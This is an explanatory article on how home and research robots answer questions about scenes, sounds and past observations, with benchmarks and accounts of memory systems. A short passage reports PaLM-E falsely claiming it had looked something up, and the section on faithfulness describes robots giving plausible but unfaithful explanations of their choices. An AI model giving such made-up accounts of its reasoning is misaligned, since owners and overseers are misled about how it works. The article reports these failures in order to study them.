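# How robots answer questions and explain their actions, and how far both can be trusted

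## What can a robot be asked, and what would a good answer be?

A robot that answers questions has a body, sensors such as cameras and microphones, and a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It can describe the room it is in, report what its cameras recorded earlier in the day, and give reasons for its actions. Work on these robots draws on computer vision, which extracts information from images, and explainable AI, which tries to make automated decisions understandable to people.

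Suppose the owner of a home robot asks it to fetch a mug. There are two on the kitchen counter, a blue one near the edge and a red one farther back, beside the kettle. The robot brings the blue one. The owner, who wanted the red one, asks "What is on the counter?", "Where did you last see my glasses?" and "Why did you take the blue mug?"

The counter question is about the present scene. If the robot's camera points at the counter, the current image contains the answer. The task is then visual question answering (VQA), which means answering a question in words about given images or video. If the robot has already carried the mug to the living room, it has to go back and look or use an older image.

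The glasses question is about the past, and perhaps about a room the robot can't currently see. Researchers call it embodied question answering (EQA) when a robot answers questions about a place from what it has already seen there or by going to look. In an office test in *GraphEQA* (2024), a wheeled robot was asked "Is my sweater on the blue couch?" It had to find the couch first, and it answered after 11 steps. A robot would answer "Where did you last see my glasses?" from its records, but "Where are my glasses?" is about the house as it is now, and an old record can't answer that if somebody has moved them.

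When the owner asks why the robot took the blue mug, the question is about the robot's own choice. A photograph of the kitchen shows what was in front of the robot, but not which feature of the scene made the robot reach for that mug. Finding that out requires looking inside the control system or running experiments on it. The owner is also implicitly asking why the robot took the blue mug rather than the red one.

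People ask all of these things, and explanations of choices are only part of what they want. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Questions about details of what the robot had done made up 21.4 percent, why-questions 9.8 percent and questions about the state of the surroundings 8.1 percent. Questions of the form "how did you know" and "how did you decide" are also about the robot's inner workings, and together with why-questions they make up about a fifth of the total. Participants rated why-questions second-lowest in importance and gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would cope with difficulties and make sure that it acted correctly. However, most of the scenes showed robots succeeding, and people might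 rate why-questions higher after a robot makes a mistake, such as bringing them the wrong mug.

### The parts of a robot that answers

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video as input and answers in text. On its own, it can describe the counter but cannot move anything. To move, a robot needs a policy, which is any system that maps its observations and instructions to its next actions. The newsletter Construction Physics uses "policy" in this broad sense for several kinds of robot AI. One common kind of policy is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

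Many robots also have a planner, a model that chooses the next step and hands it to a policy or a fixed skill to carry out. For the mug, a planner might issue "go to the kitchen", "grasp a mug" and "return to the owner". Planners and some policies also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is text that a model produces before it acts or answers. A trace for the mug might read "There are two mugs. The blue one is closer. Grasp the blue one." A post-hoc explanation is an account that a model writes after the action has been chosen.

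The step from words to motion is easiest to follow in Google DeepMind's RT-2 model. The paper *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term VLA for it. The model receives a camera image and a question such as "what action should the robot take to pick up the mug?" and outputs eight whole numbers. One indicates whether the task is over, three set how far the hand moves in each direction, three set how far it rotates, and one sets the gripper. The range of each movement is divided into 256 equal steps, so a number stands for a small displacement, which the robot carries out. The model then receives a new image and outputs new numbers. The largest version completed one to three rounds per second, and a smaller one about five. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a single errand could take dozens of rounds, and later models from the start-up Physical Intelligence produce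 up to 50 actions at once to make the motion smoother. The eight numbers don't include a reason for the action, so if the owner asks why, a model has to generate the explanation separately.

Planning is also much slower than movement. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), an overview from Grid Robotics, puts low-level control of the body at roughly 50 to 1,000 cycles per second and the skills of some commercial robots at about 5 to 200. A large general-purpose model used as the planner may need several seconds, or tens of seconds, for one decision. The planner can therefore specify only "a mug", and the policy can select which one.

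### From captioned photographs to planning robots

Research on question answering of this kind began without robots. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) assembled about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. A robot appeared only in the instructions to the question writers, who had to "stump this smart robot" with questions that any person could answer from the picture. The models worked from one fixed image and could not look elsewhere. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) instead placed a software agent at a random spot in a virtual house and asked, for example, "What color is the car?" The agent had no map and had to find the car using only its own camera before it could answer "orange". Its navigation had two layers, a planner that selected a movement and a controller that decided how long to repeat it.

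By 2022 researchers had linked a language model to a robot's learned policies, but the language model received only text. PaLM-E, presented in March 2023, also took in images (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *PaLM-E*). It could answer a question in text or write out the steps of a task for separate low-level policies to perform. From three photographs marked with the time of day, it worked out what a person had eaten for lunch and when. RT-2 followed in July and did not need a separate policy. Later systems split the work between two models again, both stronger than before. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs a reasoning model with a vision-language-action model (VLA). Google has updated both in 2026, announcing a new reasoning model in July (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*) and a new VLA in November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). General-purpose models can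 now do the planning too. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outperformed trained policies on many robot benchmarks without any training for those tasks.

### Correct, grounded, plausible and faithful

An answer is correct when it matches the facts the question is about. With the blue mug gone, "a red mug and a kettle" is a correct answer to the question about the counter.

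An answer is grounded when the robot's sensor data supports it. A guess can be correct without being grounded, and the VQA project measured how often this happens with questions about pictures. People who read only the question answered correctly 40.8 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for people who also saw the picture. A model without access to the pictures scored 50.4 percent, and the same design scored only 57.8 percent with them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the text-only models exploited regularities in the questions. For example, a model can answer that a banana is yellow without using the picture. Today's models are far stronger, but a correct answer still does not prove that the robot used its sensor data.

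Grounded answers can also be wrong. Evening light may make a gray mug look blue to the camera, or someone may have cleared the counter since the last image. When the records don't support an answer or the question is unclear, the better response is abstention, which means declining to answer. A question may be unclear because it fits more than one object, as when someone who owns two mugs asks where "the mug" is. Das and colleagues avoided this problem in their dataset by asking only about objects that occurred once in a house, since "What room is the air conditioner located in?" has no single answer in a house with two air conditioners.

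Why-questions need two more terms, "plausible" and "faithful". These usually come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an essay on language software that separates how convincing an explanation is to people from how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A robot's explanation is plausible if it convinces a listener, whether or not it is true of the robot, and faithful if it is true of the process that produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) turns faithfulness into a formal condition on cause and effect. If a robot says "I took the blue mug because it was nearest", correctness depends on whether the blue mug was nearest, and faithfulness on whether nearness decided the robot's choice.

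Suppose that the demonstrations from which the robot's policy learned contained mostly blue mugs, and that the policy would have gone for the blue mug wherever it stood. Suppose also that the red mug has old coffee at the bottom, which the camera could not see from its angle. The owner might hear any of these answers:

| Answer to "Why did you take the blue mug?" | Correct about the facts? | Grounded? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
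|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was the nearest mug." | Yes | Yes, the camera image shows it | Yes | No, the arm would have passed a nearer red mug |
| "The red mug was dirty." | Yes, by luck | No, no image shows the inside | Yes | No, dirt played no part |
| "I learned mostly from blue mugs." | Yes | No, the robot's sensors did not record its training | Hardly, to most owners | Yes |

"It was the nearest mug" is likely to do the most harm, because the owner can check it against the counter, find it true, and wrongly conclude that the robot will bring the red mug tomorrow if it stands in front. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) similarly notes that when a model explains its answer about an image, the explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, if the model reached the answer in another way. Moving the red mug to the front, changing nothing else, and repeating the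 request would expose the owner's error. This kind of test is called an intervention. It changes one input, or one line of a reasoning trace, to show whether the action changes too.

A faithful explanation can also be false about the world. Suppose a different robot's vision software mistakes a red bowl in the sink for the red mug, so its planner rules out the supposed mug as unwashed and picks the blue one. If the robot then explains that "the red mug was in the sink", the statement is false, but it accurately gives the robot's reason for the choice. It is also the most useful explanation for anyone who has to repair the robot, because it points to the faulty detection, which an explanation that better matched the kitchen would have hidden.

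Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. When researchers ask people to rate explanations, the ratings measure plausibility. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that the way developers train language models favors explanations that sound right over faithful ones.

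PaLM-E once gave a false account of where its answer came from. After answering a question about two basketball teams in a photograph, it added "i am not basketball fan, i just google it". Many people have written something like that online, but PaLM-E, as Driess and colleagues describe it, generated text from a prompt and images and had no search engine to consult. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model in a household robot may also make up its answers if it has no access to records of what the robot did and how it decided.

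Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to speak aloud leaves out most of the computation behind an action, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to remain unattainable. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given task or range of inputs, and whether that is enough for how people use it. For example, a robot's explanations might closely match how it chooses a mug but barely match how it chooses a route through the house.

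## How does a model turn images and sound into an answer?

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding. To answer "What is on the counter?", a VLM needs the camera image as embeddings too.

### From camera frame to spoken reply

The software cuts each frame into square patches. For example, cutting a frame of 224 by 224 pixels into patches 14 pixels on a side gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. A patch has 196 pixels with three color values each, or 588 numbers.

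A vision encoder, a neural network already trained on many pictures, turns each patch into a new list of, say, 1,024 numbers. As it does this, it relates every patch to all the others. On its own, a patch with a curve of red ceramic could belong to a mug or a bowl, but the encoder's output for that patch can also reflect the handle in the next patch and the kettle nearby.

The language model's word embeddings might be 4,096 numbers long, so a projection converts each of the encoder's lists to that length. The simplest projection is h = Wv + b, where v is the encoder's list for one patch, W is a learned grid of 4,096 × 1,024 numbers, b is a learned list of 4,096 numbers, and h is the converted list. The model then receives one sequence, with 256 entries from the image followed by the tokens of the question.

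From this point a VLM works like any chatbot. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software selects one, and the model runs again with that token added to the sequence. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), a paper on a robot model from the DeepCybo team, gives the usual formula for the probability of a whole answer y, given an input x:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

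The input x is the image and the question, and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer in order. RT-2 generates the numbers for its movements the same way.

Suppose the reply so far is "A red mug and a". The model might give "kettle" a probability of 0.80 and "toaster" 0.05. Both the image patches and the preceding words influence these probabilities. If the kitchen is dark and the patches contain little information, "kettle" may still be the most probable word, because kettles and mugs often occur together in the training data. The owner would then hear the same sentence as in a well-lit kitchen, but only the answer from the well-lit kitchen is grounded in the image.

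The last step is turning the answer into speech. Google's current reasoning model for robots accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, according to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026). A separate speech program has to read the answer aloud.

Video makes the sequence much longer because every frame adds more patches. According to its model card, Gemini Robotics ER 2 has a context window (the amount of material it can take in at once) of up to 128k tokens. Developers cut and compress frames in different ways, so the table below is an illustration, not a description of Google's model. It assumes 14-pixel patches, one token per patch and a window of 128,000 tokens.

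| Frame size in pixels | Tokens per frame | Frames that fit | Video length at one frame per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 256 | 500 | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| 448 × 448 | 1,024 | 125 | 2 minutes 5 seconds |
| 896 × 896 | 4,096 | 31 | 31 seconds |

The question and any instructions also use tokens, so the actual figures would be slightly lower. Small frames save tokens but lose detail. If a 224-pixel frame covers two meters of counter, each patch covers 12.5 centimeters, and a mug is about nine pixels wide. A pair of glasses on the far side of the room could be too blurred to recognize. Sampling frames less often also saves tokens, but at one frame per second a robot can miss a hand taking the mug.

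### Two routes for sound

The older way to handle sound is to transcribe it. A speech recognizer turns the owner's question into text, and the language model processes the text as if someone had typed it. This works with any language model, but the transcript drops the speaker's identity and tone of voice, as Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm*. It also leaves out sounds other than speech, such as a mug breaking.

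The other route is to encode the audio directly. Software converts the recording into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong the sound is at each pitch and moment. An audio encoder processes this grid much as a vision encoder processes a picture, and a projection fits the result to the language model. *OmniEcho* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses seven tokens per second for what a sound is and another seven for where it comes from. A minute of sound takes 840 tokens, fewer than four of the smallest frames in the table would take.

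A model can recognize a crash from a single audio channel, but that channel carries little information about where the sound came from. Liu and colleagues used first-order ambisonics, a four-channel format that preserves direction. Their model sends each recording through two encoders, an existing one that recognizes sounds and a new one that locates them.

Suppose the blue mug falls off the counter while the robot is facing the other way, and the owner calls out, "What was that?" The camera recorded nothing useful, but the sound could reveal when something fell, roughly where, and perhaps that it was ceramic. Sound could also reveal that a tap is running in a room the robot has left. In *MuSTMM* (2026), a study of robots that respond to household sounds, the planner's instructions link running water to going to the sink and shutting off the water, and a doorbell to opening the door.

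Sometimes the robot has to make the sound itself. *Listen Before Act* (2026) describes simulated tasks in which a robot arm must choose among three objects that look identical, so an image can't show which one is right. In some tasks, such as finding the box with something inside, the arm has to pick up an object and shake it before there is anything to hear.

Sounds are also easier to miss than objects. A mug stays in view for many frames, so a second-old image is usually good enough, but a microwave's beep is brief. Many robot policies carry out a short series of movements before they process new input, a gap that Nie and colleagues call the "Blind Execution Interval". A beep may start and end within that gap. Their system, HEAR, therefore keeps a running memory of recent sound. It succeeded in 81 percent of trials on simulated tasks that depended on sound, and in 70 percent across four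 tasks with a real arm. A robot that has to answer "Has the microwave finished?" also needs such a memory, unless the microwave's display is in view.

Speech and images can also refer to different moments. *Enhancing Explainability with Multimodal Context Representations for Smarter Robots* (Viswanath, Veeramacheneni and Buschmeier, 2025) gives the example of a robot that hears a request to put the blue cup in the dishwasher when its camera has shown a dishwasher but no blue cup. The paper proposes a module that would match the words to images from other times, so that the robot could wait, look around or ask. It describes only a design and reports no test results.

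### Compressing a clip into 32 embeddings

Some models shorten the sequence before it reaches the language model. One is AVBLIP, which Hori, Masuyama and colleagues adapted at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories (*Robot Confirmation Generation and Action Planning Using Long-context Q-Former*, 2025). It takes a clip of someone cooking and generates steps for a one-armed robot, along with a sentence that lets a person check the plan before the robot moves.

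Separate encoders first process the images, the motion and the audio. Their output grows with the length of the clip, but a component called a Q-former, short for querying transformer, always reduces it to 32 embeddings. The Q-former has 32 queries, which are lists of 768 numbers that it learns during training. Each query assigns a weight to every moment of the encoded clip and collects a weighted mixture of them. One query might learn to give most weight to moments when something hits hot oil, although nobody assigns the queries such roles. Without this reduction, a 20-second clip would take 5,120 tokens for the images alone, at one small frame per second and 256 tokens per frame. A projection then passes the 32 embeddings to a language model, which stays unchanged during training.

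This compression can lose the details that an owner would ask about. For a clip of fish coming out of a frying pan, the basic model generated "remove the patties from the oil". For a clip of a woman chopping cabbage, it described grating parmesan over a salad. Hori and colleagues then fed text, including the transcribed speech, directly to the language model, because speech often includes the exact names of ingredients and utensils. They also added a second Q-former for the surrounding clips. The new version named both the fish and the cabbage correctly. The speech in the cabbage clip was about something else, so that correction probably came from the neighboring clips or from another model's description of the video.

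### Where the questions and answers come from

A model needs examples to learn from, and ordinary captioned photographs rarely show a gripper closing around a cup. For *RoboVQA*, Sermanet, Ding and colleagues (2023) collected 238 hours of video in three office buildings. In some recordings, an operator carried out users' requests by steering a robot remotely. In others, a person did the task by hand or with a grasping tool. Workers then divided each recording into short steps and labeled them. Because the order of the steps was known, a program could generate ten types of question without further human work. For example, if a video stops just after the step "put the purple marker on the table", the answer to whether the robot has completed that step is yes.

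This produced 829,502 pairs of video and text. Sermanet and colleagues used them to train a model with 383 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They compared it with a 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E on 854 planning steps. Human supervisors had to correct 44.0 percent of the small model's steps and 81.4 percent of PaLM-E's. PaLM-E had not trained on this dataset, so the result is better evidence about the value of the data than about the design of the two models. Using 16 video frames instead of one also reduced errors on the questions by 19 percent on average, which makes sense because a still image of a hand on a drawer doesn't show whether the drawer is opening or closing.

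Human labels are expensive, and a robot's own sensors can replace some of them. *Robo2VLM* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) derived the correct answers to its questions from how far the gripper was open, the force on it and the position of the arm. Simple rules divide each recording into phases. For example, they classify a moment as contact if the gripper has closed and stopped moving and the force on it exceeds a set threshold. The program can then pair a camera image with a question such as "Is this a stable grasp?" and take the answer from the sensors. The method produced 684,710 questions, each with five options, from about 176,000 recordings of real robots.

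The best model they tested, an open model from 2025 called Qwen 2.5 VL-32B, answered 41.3 percent of the questions correctly when it reasoned step by step. Guessing would give about 20 percent. The model scored 90.5 percent on whether an object was within reach, compared with 96.7 percent for a human evaluator. As the researchers trained another model, LLaVA 1.6, on more of their examples, its accuracy on the same kind of question rose from 29.3 to 80.2 percent.

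Scores were much lower on questions about the direction from the gripper to an object. The human evaluator got 60 percent right, and the best of the three models in that comparison got 19.4 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that one image may not contain enough depth information. If so, the arm's sensors provide exact answers to some of these questions that nobody could work out from the image. Badly calibrated sensors can also put wrong answers into the dataset.

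Developers now also use AI models to produce data. For *PhysBrain 1.5*, the DeepCybo team had specialized models label the objects, distances and actions in about 30,000 hours of video of people at work. For the test in *ERQA-Plus* (Yang and Fernando, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote and revised the questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro graded their quality. On a sample of 300 questions, the correlation between Gemini's grades and human grades was 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Yang and Fernando conclude that such automatic judges are not good enough to work alone.

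### What current models score

ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering), which Google DeepMind introduced in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), is a common test of how well models answer questions about robot scenes. Its 400 multiple-choice questions, with answers labeled by hand, cover topics such as where objects are, what would happen if a gripper followed a line drawn on the image, and whether a task is complete. In one question, the model is shown three dials and has to choose how to turn the bottom one to match the other two. More than a quarter of the questions use several images, and these questions tend to be harder.

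In February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental had the best result, 48.3 percent. When told to reason step by step, it reached 54.8 percent and got the dial question right. Small open models have only now come close to 48.3 percent. *ABot-ER* (2026), published in October, reports 47.3 percent for its own model and between 35.2 and 46.1 percent for nine others, most of which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hansen and Xu report that a newer Google model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, had the highest ERQA accuracy of the models they compared.

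Small models look much better across a wider set of tests. *PhysBrain 1.5* reports averages over 28 tests of perception, spatial understanding, planning and related skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 73.3, Gemini 3.6 Flash 73.0 and DeepCybo's own 8-billion-parameter model 72.5. According to Yang and Fernando, models of about that size can run in close to real time on the computers that robots typically carry. A robot may therefore be able to answer many questions without sending images of the owner's home to a data center. However, a model with a high average can still be weak at the kind of question an owner asks most.

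ERQA-Plus was designed to expose such weaknesses. Its 1,766 questions are sorted into 12 types of reasoning and use 711 images, 630 of them from ERQA. The best model in the comparison, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, answered 83.4 percent correctly, and a related model with 8 billion parameters reached 81.9 percent. These scores are far above the usual ERQA results for small models even though most of the images are the same, so the new questions are probably easier.

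On questions about the order and timing of events, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 46.7 percent, while RoboBrain2.5-8B, a smaller model trained for robotics, scored 73.3 percent. Yang and Fernando treat this as evidence that suitable training can make up for size, but the evidence is thin. Every score in this category is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that it contains only 15 questions, of which the two models would have answered 7 and 11 correctly. Because all the images are stills, the test is also a poor measure of how well a model follows events as they happen.

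Google's results for ER 2 are more informative on that point because they come from video. In one test, the model has to place each frame of a task in one of five stages, from 0–20 percent complete to 80–100 percent. It chose the correct stage 57.4 percent of the time. At that accuracy, a robot asked "How far along are you?" would name the wrong stage more than two times in five, though many of those answers might be off by only one stage. In the other test, the model has to find the frame in which a particular event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. Hansen and Xu report 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough to tell the owner when the coffee was poured, but a robot that stops pouring a second late may overfill the cup.

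Models that answer questions better also seem to act better. In *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,052 questions based on real robot trials, such as whether the robot had made a mistake and what a person nearby wanted. A model's score on these questions correlated strongly with its success at handling objects when it served as the basis of a robot's policy.

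### Few tests need sound

None of these scores shows whether a robot could answer "What was that noise?", and only a few tests include such questions. *From Instruction to Event* (2026) notes that robotics research has used sound mainly for navigation and for handling objects. Audio data are also scarce. Chen and colleagues built their questions from Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot recordings. Nie and colleagues say this collection has no synchronized microphone recordings. *CAVER* (2025), which describes a robot that collects its own sound data by interacting with objects, also notes a lack of large labeled audio datasets.

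*EgoSound* (2026), the largest of the sound tests described here, has 7,315 questions about 900 video clips from wearable cameras. Blind people recorded most of the clips. The questions cover what made a sound, how often it occurred, where it came from and why. Two human evaluators averaged 83.9 percent on a sample, and the best model tested, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking-30B, scored 56.7 percent on the full set. The researchers left out Google's Gemini models because one had helped write the questions, so the gap between people and the strongest current models may be smaller.

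When the researchers removed the video and kept the sound, the best model's score fell by only 6 points on questions about the sound itself, such as its loudness or duration, but by 28.1 points on questions about where the sound came from. The model had evidently relied on the picture to locate many of the sounds, and the picture would not help a robot when the mug breaks behind it.

*OmniEcho* tests that situation with 2,972 questions, for example about the direction of a buzzing phone or which of four points on a map a sound came from. For most of the questions, actors performed scripts in which many of the sounds came from outside the camera's view, and a four-channel microphone recorded them. The model that Liu and colleagues built for *OmniEcho* scored 28.5 percent overall. It found the right point on the map 47.5 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing, but named the right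 direction only 22.6 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent for guessing. Qwen3-Omni, the general model they based it on, scored 22.3 percent on the map and 16.3 percent on direction. Qwen3-Omni received only one channel of sound, so its low scores partly reflect missing information. A home robot with one microphone would have the same limit, however good its language model was.

*Hear, Localize, and Reason* (2026) tests models in simulated rooms, where a correct answer might be that a hair dryer is running 2.7 meters away, to the front left. In the *SAVVY* (2025) test, the model has to imagine that it is a robot standing beside a given object and work out which direction a sound or a voice came from. *EgoAVU* (2026) includes yes-or-no questions about whether a sound occurred, which can catch models that invent sounds.

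The recordings in *EgoSound* and *OmniEcho* come from people, and those in *Hear, Localize, and Reason* come from a simulator. A working robot's motors would add noise, which Nie and colleagues describe as a particular problem when the robot has to listen while it moves. The robot could therefore score lower than these results on questions about sounds.

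## How does a robot answer about things it cannot see at the moment?

When the owner asks "Where did you last see my glasses?", the answer is usually not in the current camera image. The robot can search its stored observations or go through the house and look. *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) names these two settings and provides a test that covers both.

In episodic-memory question answering, the system answers from a recording of a tour through a building. In active question answering, a simulated robot starts at a given spot without a recording and moves around until it can answer. People who had watched the tours wrote the 1,636 questions, which concern more than 180 real places. For 557 of the questions, the researchers had 3D scans that a simulated robot can move through, so they used these questions in both settings.

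### Scoring the answer and the route

The answers are free text, and "on the kitchen island" and "next to the fruit bowl" may both be right. Majumdar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 compare each answer with human answers and give it a score σ from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct). Their measure, LLM-Match, converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 100 percent and averages them over all N questions:

C = (1/N) × Σ (σᵢ − 1)/4 × 100%

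On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4's scores correlated with human scores at 0.91, about as high as the correlation between two human scorers.

In the active setting, a second measure takes account of the route. It multiplies each answer's value by l/max(p, l), where p is the number of steps the robot took and l is the length of a reference path known to show enough for an answer. A robot that takes twice as many steps as the reference gets half the credit, and a shorter route earns no bonus. Suppose a robot gets three questions, each with a reference path of 20 steps:

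| Question | Score σ | (σ − 1)/4 | Steps taken | Path weight | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where are my glasses? | 5 | 1 | 40 | 20/40 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What color is the sofa? | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 20/20 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Is the back door open? | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20/20 = 1 | 0 |

The LLM-Match score is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 50 percent, and the path-weighted score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 33.3 percent.

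In 2024, people who watched the recordings scored 86.8 percent. GPT-4V, which received 50 frames from each tour, scored 49.6 percent, and GPT-4 without any images scored 33.5 percent by guessing. In the active setting, GPT-4V scored 41.8 percent, but only 7.5 percent when the score was weighted by path length, because the robot explored the whole building regardless of the question. LLM-Match counts declining to answer as a wrong answer, so it rewards guessing.

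### Searching a house with a question in mind

A more efficient robot uses the question to decide where to look. *FAST-EQA*, by Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues (2026), is a system that does this. For "Where are my glasses?", its search would run as follows:

1. A language model lists the objects to find and the rooms where they are likely to be. For a lost blanket, it listed the bedroom and the living room. For glasses, it might add the bathroom.
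2. The robot turns in a full circle. Its depth camera measures distances, and the software builds a 3D grid that records which cells are occupied and which ones the robot has seen.
3. The software lists places where the robot could continue. Most systems use every boundary between explored and unexplored space, called a frontier. *FAST-EQA* looks for doorways and hallways instead, which appear in the grid as free cells with occupied cells close by on both sides. It groups neighboring cells of this kind and treats the center of each group as a destination.
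4. It ranks the destinations, putting larger groups and those near unexplored space first.
5. The robot moves up to three meters. A small VLM then names the rooms in view. If one of them is on the list, the robot enters it and turns in a circle again.
6. Inside a listed room, GPT-4o checks whether the stored images and the current view are enough for an answer. If they are, it reasons step by step and answers. Otherwise the search continues until the robot reaches a limit on steps.

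The question affects the route only through the list of rooms, and the ranking in step 4 does not depend on it. Other systems use the question directly to choose among frontiers. *GraphEQA* links each frontier to up to three objects within two meters, so its planner can choose a frontier beside a nightstand when looking for a bedroom.

During the search, *FAST-EQA* keeps only a fixed number of images for each object it is looking for. It ranks them by this formula:

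relevance = λ × similarity(image, object) + (1 − λ) × P("yes")

The similarity comes from CLIP, a model that compares pictures with words. P("yes") is the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether the image is enough to answer the question, and λ balances the two. A close-up of the glasses might match the word "glasses" well but not show which room they are in, so the second term would lower its rank. The limit keeps the memory small however long the search lasts, but images chosen for the glasses may be useless if the owner asks about a phone next.

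Zhang and colleagues tested *FAST-EQA* on four sets of questions in simulated buildings. On HM-EQA, a multiple-choice test, it answered 69.2 percent correctly, compared with 63.5 percent for *GraphEQA*, which also used GPT-4o. *GraphEQA* reached 67.0 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model also affects the score. On EXPRESS-Bench, which has more than 2,000 open questions, *FAST-EQA* scored 68.7 percent, compared with 64.0 percent for the best earlier system. It trailed MemoryEQA on questions that compare several objects, scoring 50.5 percent to MemoryEQA's 55.1. It also trailed 3D-Mem on a 184-question subset of OpenEQA's active setting, by 49.0 percent to 52.6, or 27.7 to 42.0 with path weighting.

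*FAST-EQA*'s main advantage is speed. A step took 2.5 seconds on a data-center chip, compared with 14.5 seconds for 3D-Mem, although the system took more steps than any other in the HM-EQA comparison. The doorways seem to matter most for accuracy. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary frontiers, correct answers fell from 76 to 67 out of 100. Removing the step-by-step reasoning led to only four fewer correct answers, too small a difference to support a firm conclusion. GPT-4o's answers varied from run to run, and it sometimes ended a search too early.

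Other systems published in 2026 score higher in OpenEQA's active setting. *Hypothesis Graph Refinement* (2026) reports 55.9 percent on the 184-question subset, or 45.0 percent with path weighting. Its system records guesses about what lies beyond each frontier and deletes the wrong ones when the robot gets there. *HIMM* (2026) reports 65.6 percent, or 48.7 percent with path weighting. People answering from recordings scored 85.1 percent on the full set of active questions.

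### What to store before anyone asks

A robot can say where it last saw the glasses only if it stored the right information hours earlier, before anyone mentioned them, whereas a robot that sets out to find them already knows what it is looking for.

The simplest memory is raw video, which keeps everything the camera captured but soon exceeds the model's context window. *ReMEmbR* (Anwar, Welsh and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o could not process recordings longer than seven minutes as frames.

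In their own system, a VLM captions each three-second segment of video, and the robot saves each caption with the time and its own position. To answer a question, a language model searches the captions by words, place or time, and can search again after reading the results, for up to three rounds. The system took about 25 seconds to answer a question about a 21.5-minute recording, while the model that used frames took about 90 seconds for a 5.5-minute one. On recordings longer than seven minutes, it answered 61 percent of the questions correctly. However, the test counted a location as correct if it was within 15 meters, which is reasonable on a university campus but too imprecise for finding glasses at home.

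Mistakes in captions also carry over into the robot's answers. When someone asked for the soda machine, the robot drove to a water fountain because the captioning model had described the fountain as a "silver machine". *RAVEN* (2026) avoids captions by storing an embedding of each image with its place and time, so the search compares the question with the images themselves.

*3D-Mem* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes software that stores a small selection of images. The software first lists all the objects it has detected and looks for one image that shows them all. If there is none, it divides the objects into two groups by their position on the floor and tries again with each group. When several images would do, it picks the one with the most objects. A single image might then represent the whole kitchen counter. To answer a question, a VLM first picks the relevant kinds of object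 from a list, and the software filters out images that contain none of them.

A scene graph replaces the pictures with a network. Its nodes are objects and rooms, often with positions, and its links are relations such as "on" or "inside". Yang and colleagues object that this leaves out too much to answer questions such as "Is there enough room to place a coffee table in front of the armchair?" A picture shows the free space, but a graph contains only the objects' outlines and a few words about how they relate.

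*GraphEQA* combines a graph with the current view and the two stored images that best match the question. It answered 63.5 percent of questions correctly and with high confidence, compared with 45.7 percent using images alone and 13.6 percent using the graph alone. The images-only version also had to explore at random, so its lower score reflects worse navigation as well as a poorer memory. Written as text, the graph averaged 5,425 tokens, more than 11 of the system's images would take.

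Each kind of memory can lose the glasses in a different way:

| Memory | What it may keep | How it can lose the glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frames | Every view of the glasses, in order | The recording is too long for the model, or the glasses are too small to make out |
| Captions | "Glasses beside a kettle", with a place and a time | The caption mentions only the kettle |
| Selected images | The glasses and what was around them | The software keeps an image in which something hides them, or two images show them in different places and neither has a time |
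| Scene graph | A "glasses" node with a position and a room | The detector has no category for glasses, or the graph has the wrong room |

Comparing whole systems does not show which kind of memory is best, because the systems differ in their models as well as their memory. In *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed only what the robot stored. In 53 simulated tasks, a robot followed a scripted tour before it received any requests. Then, without any new images, it had to fetch an object or answer a question, such as which room a satchel was in. Every version kept a text record of the objects it had seen, but this record left out their colors.

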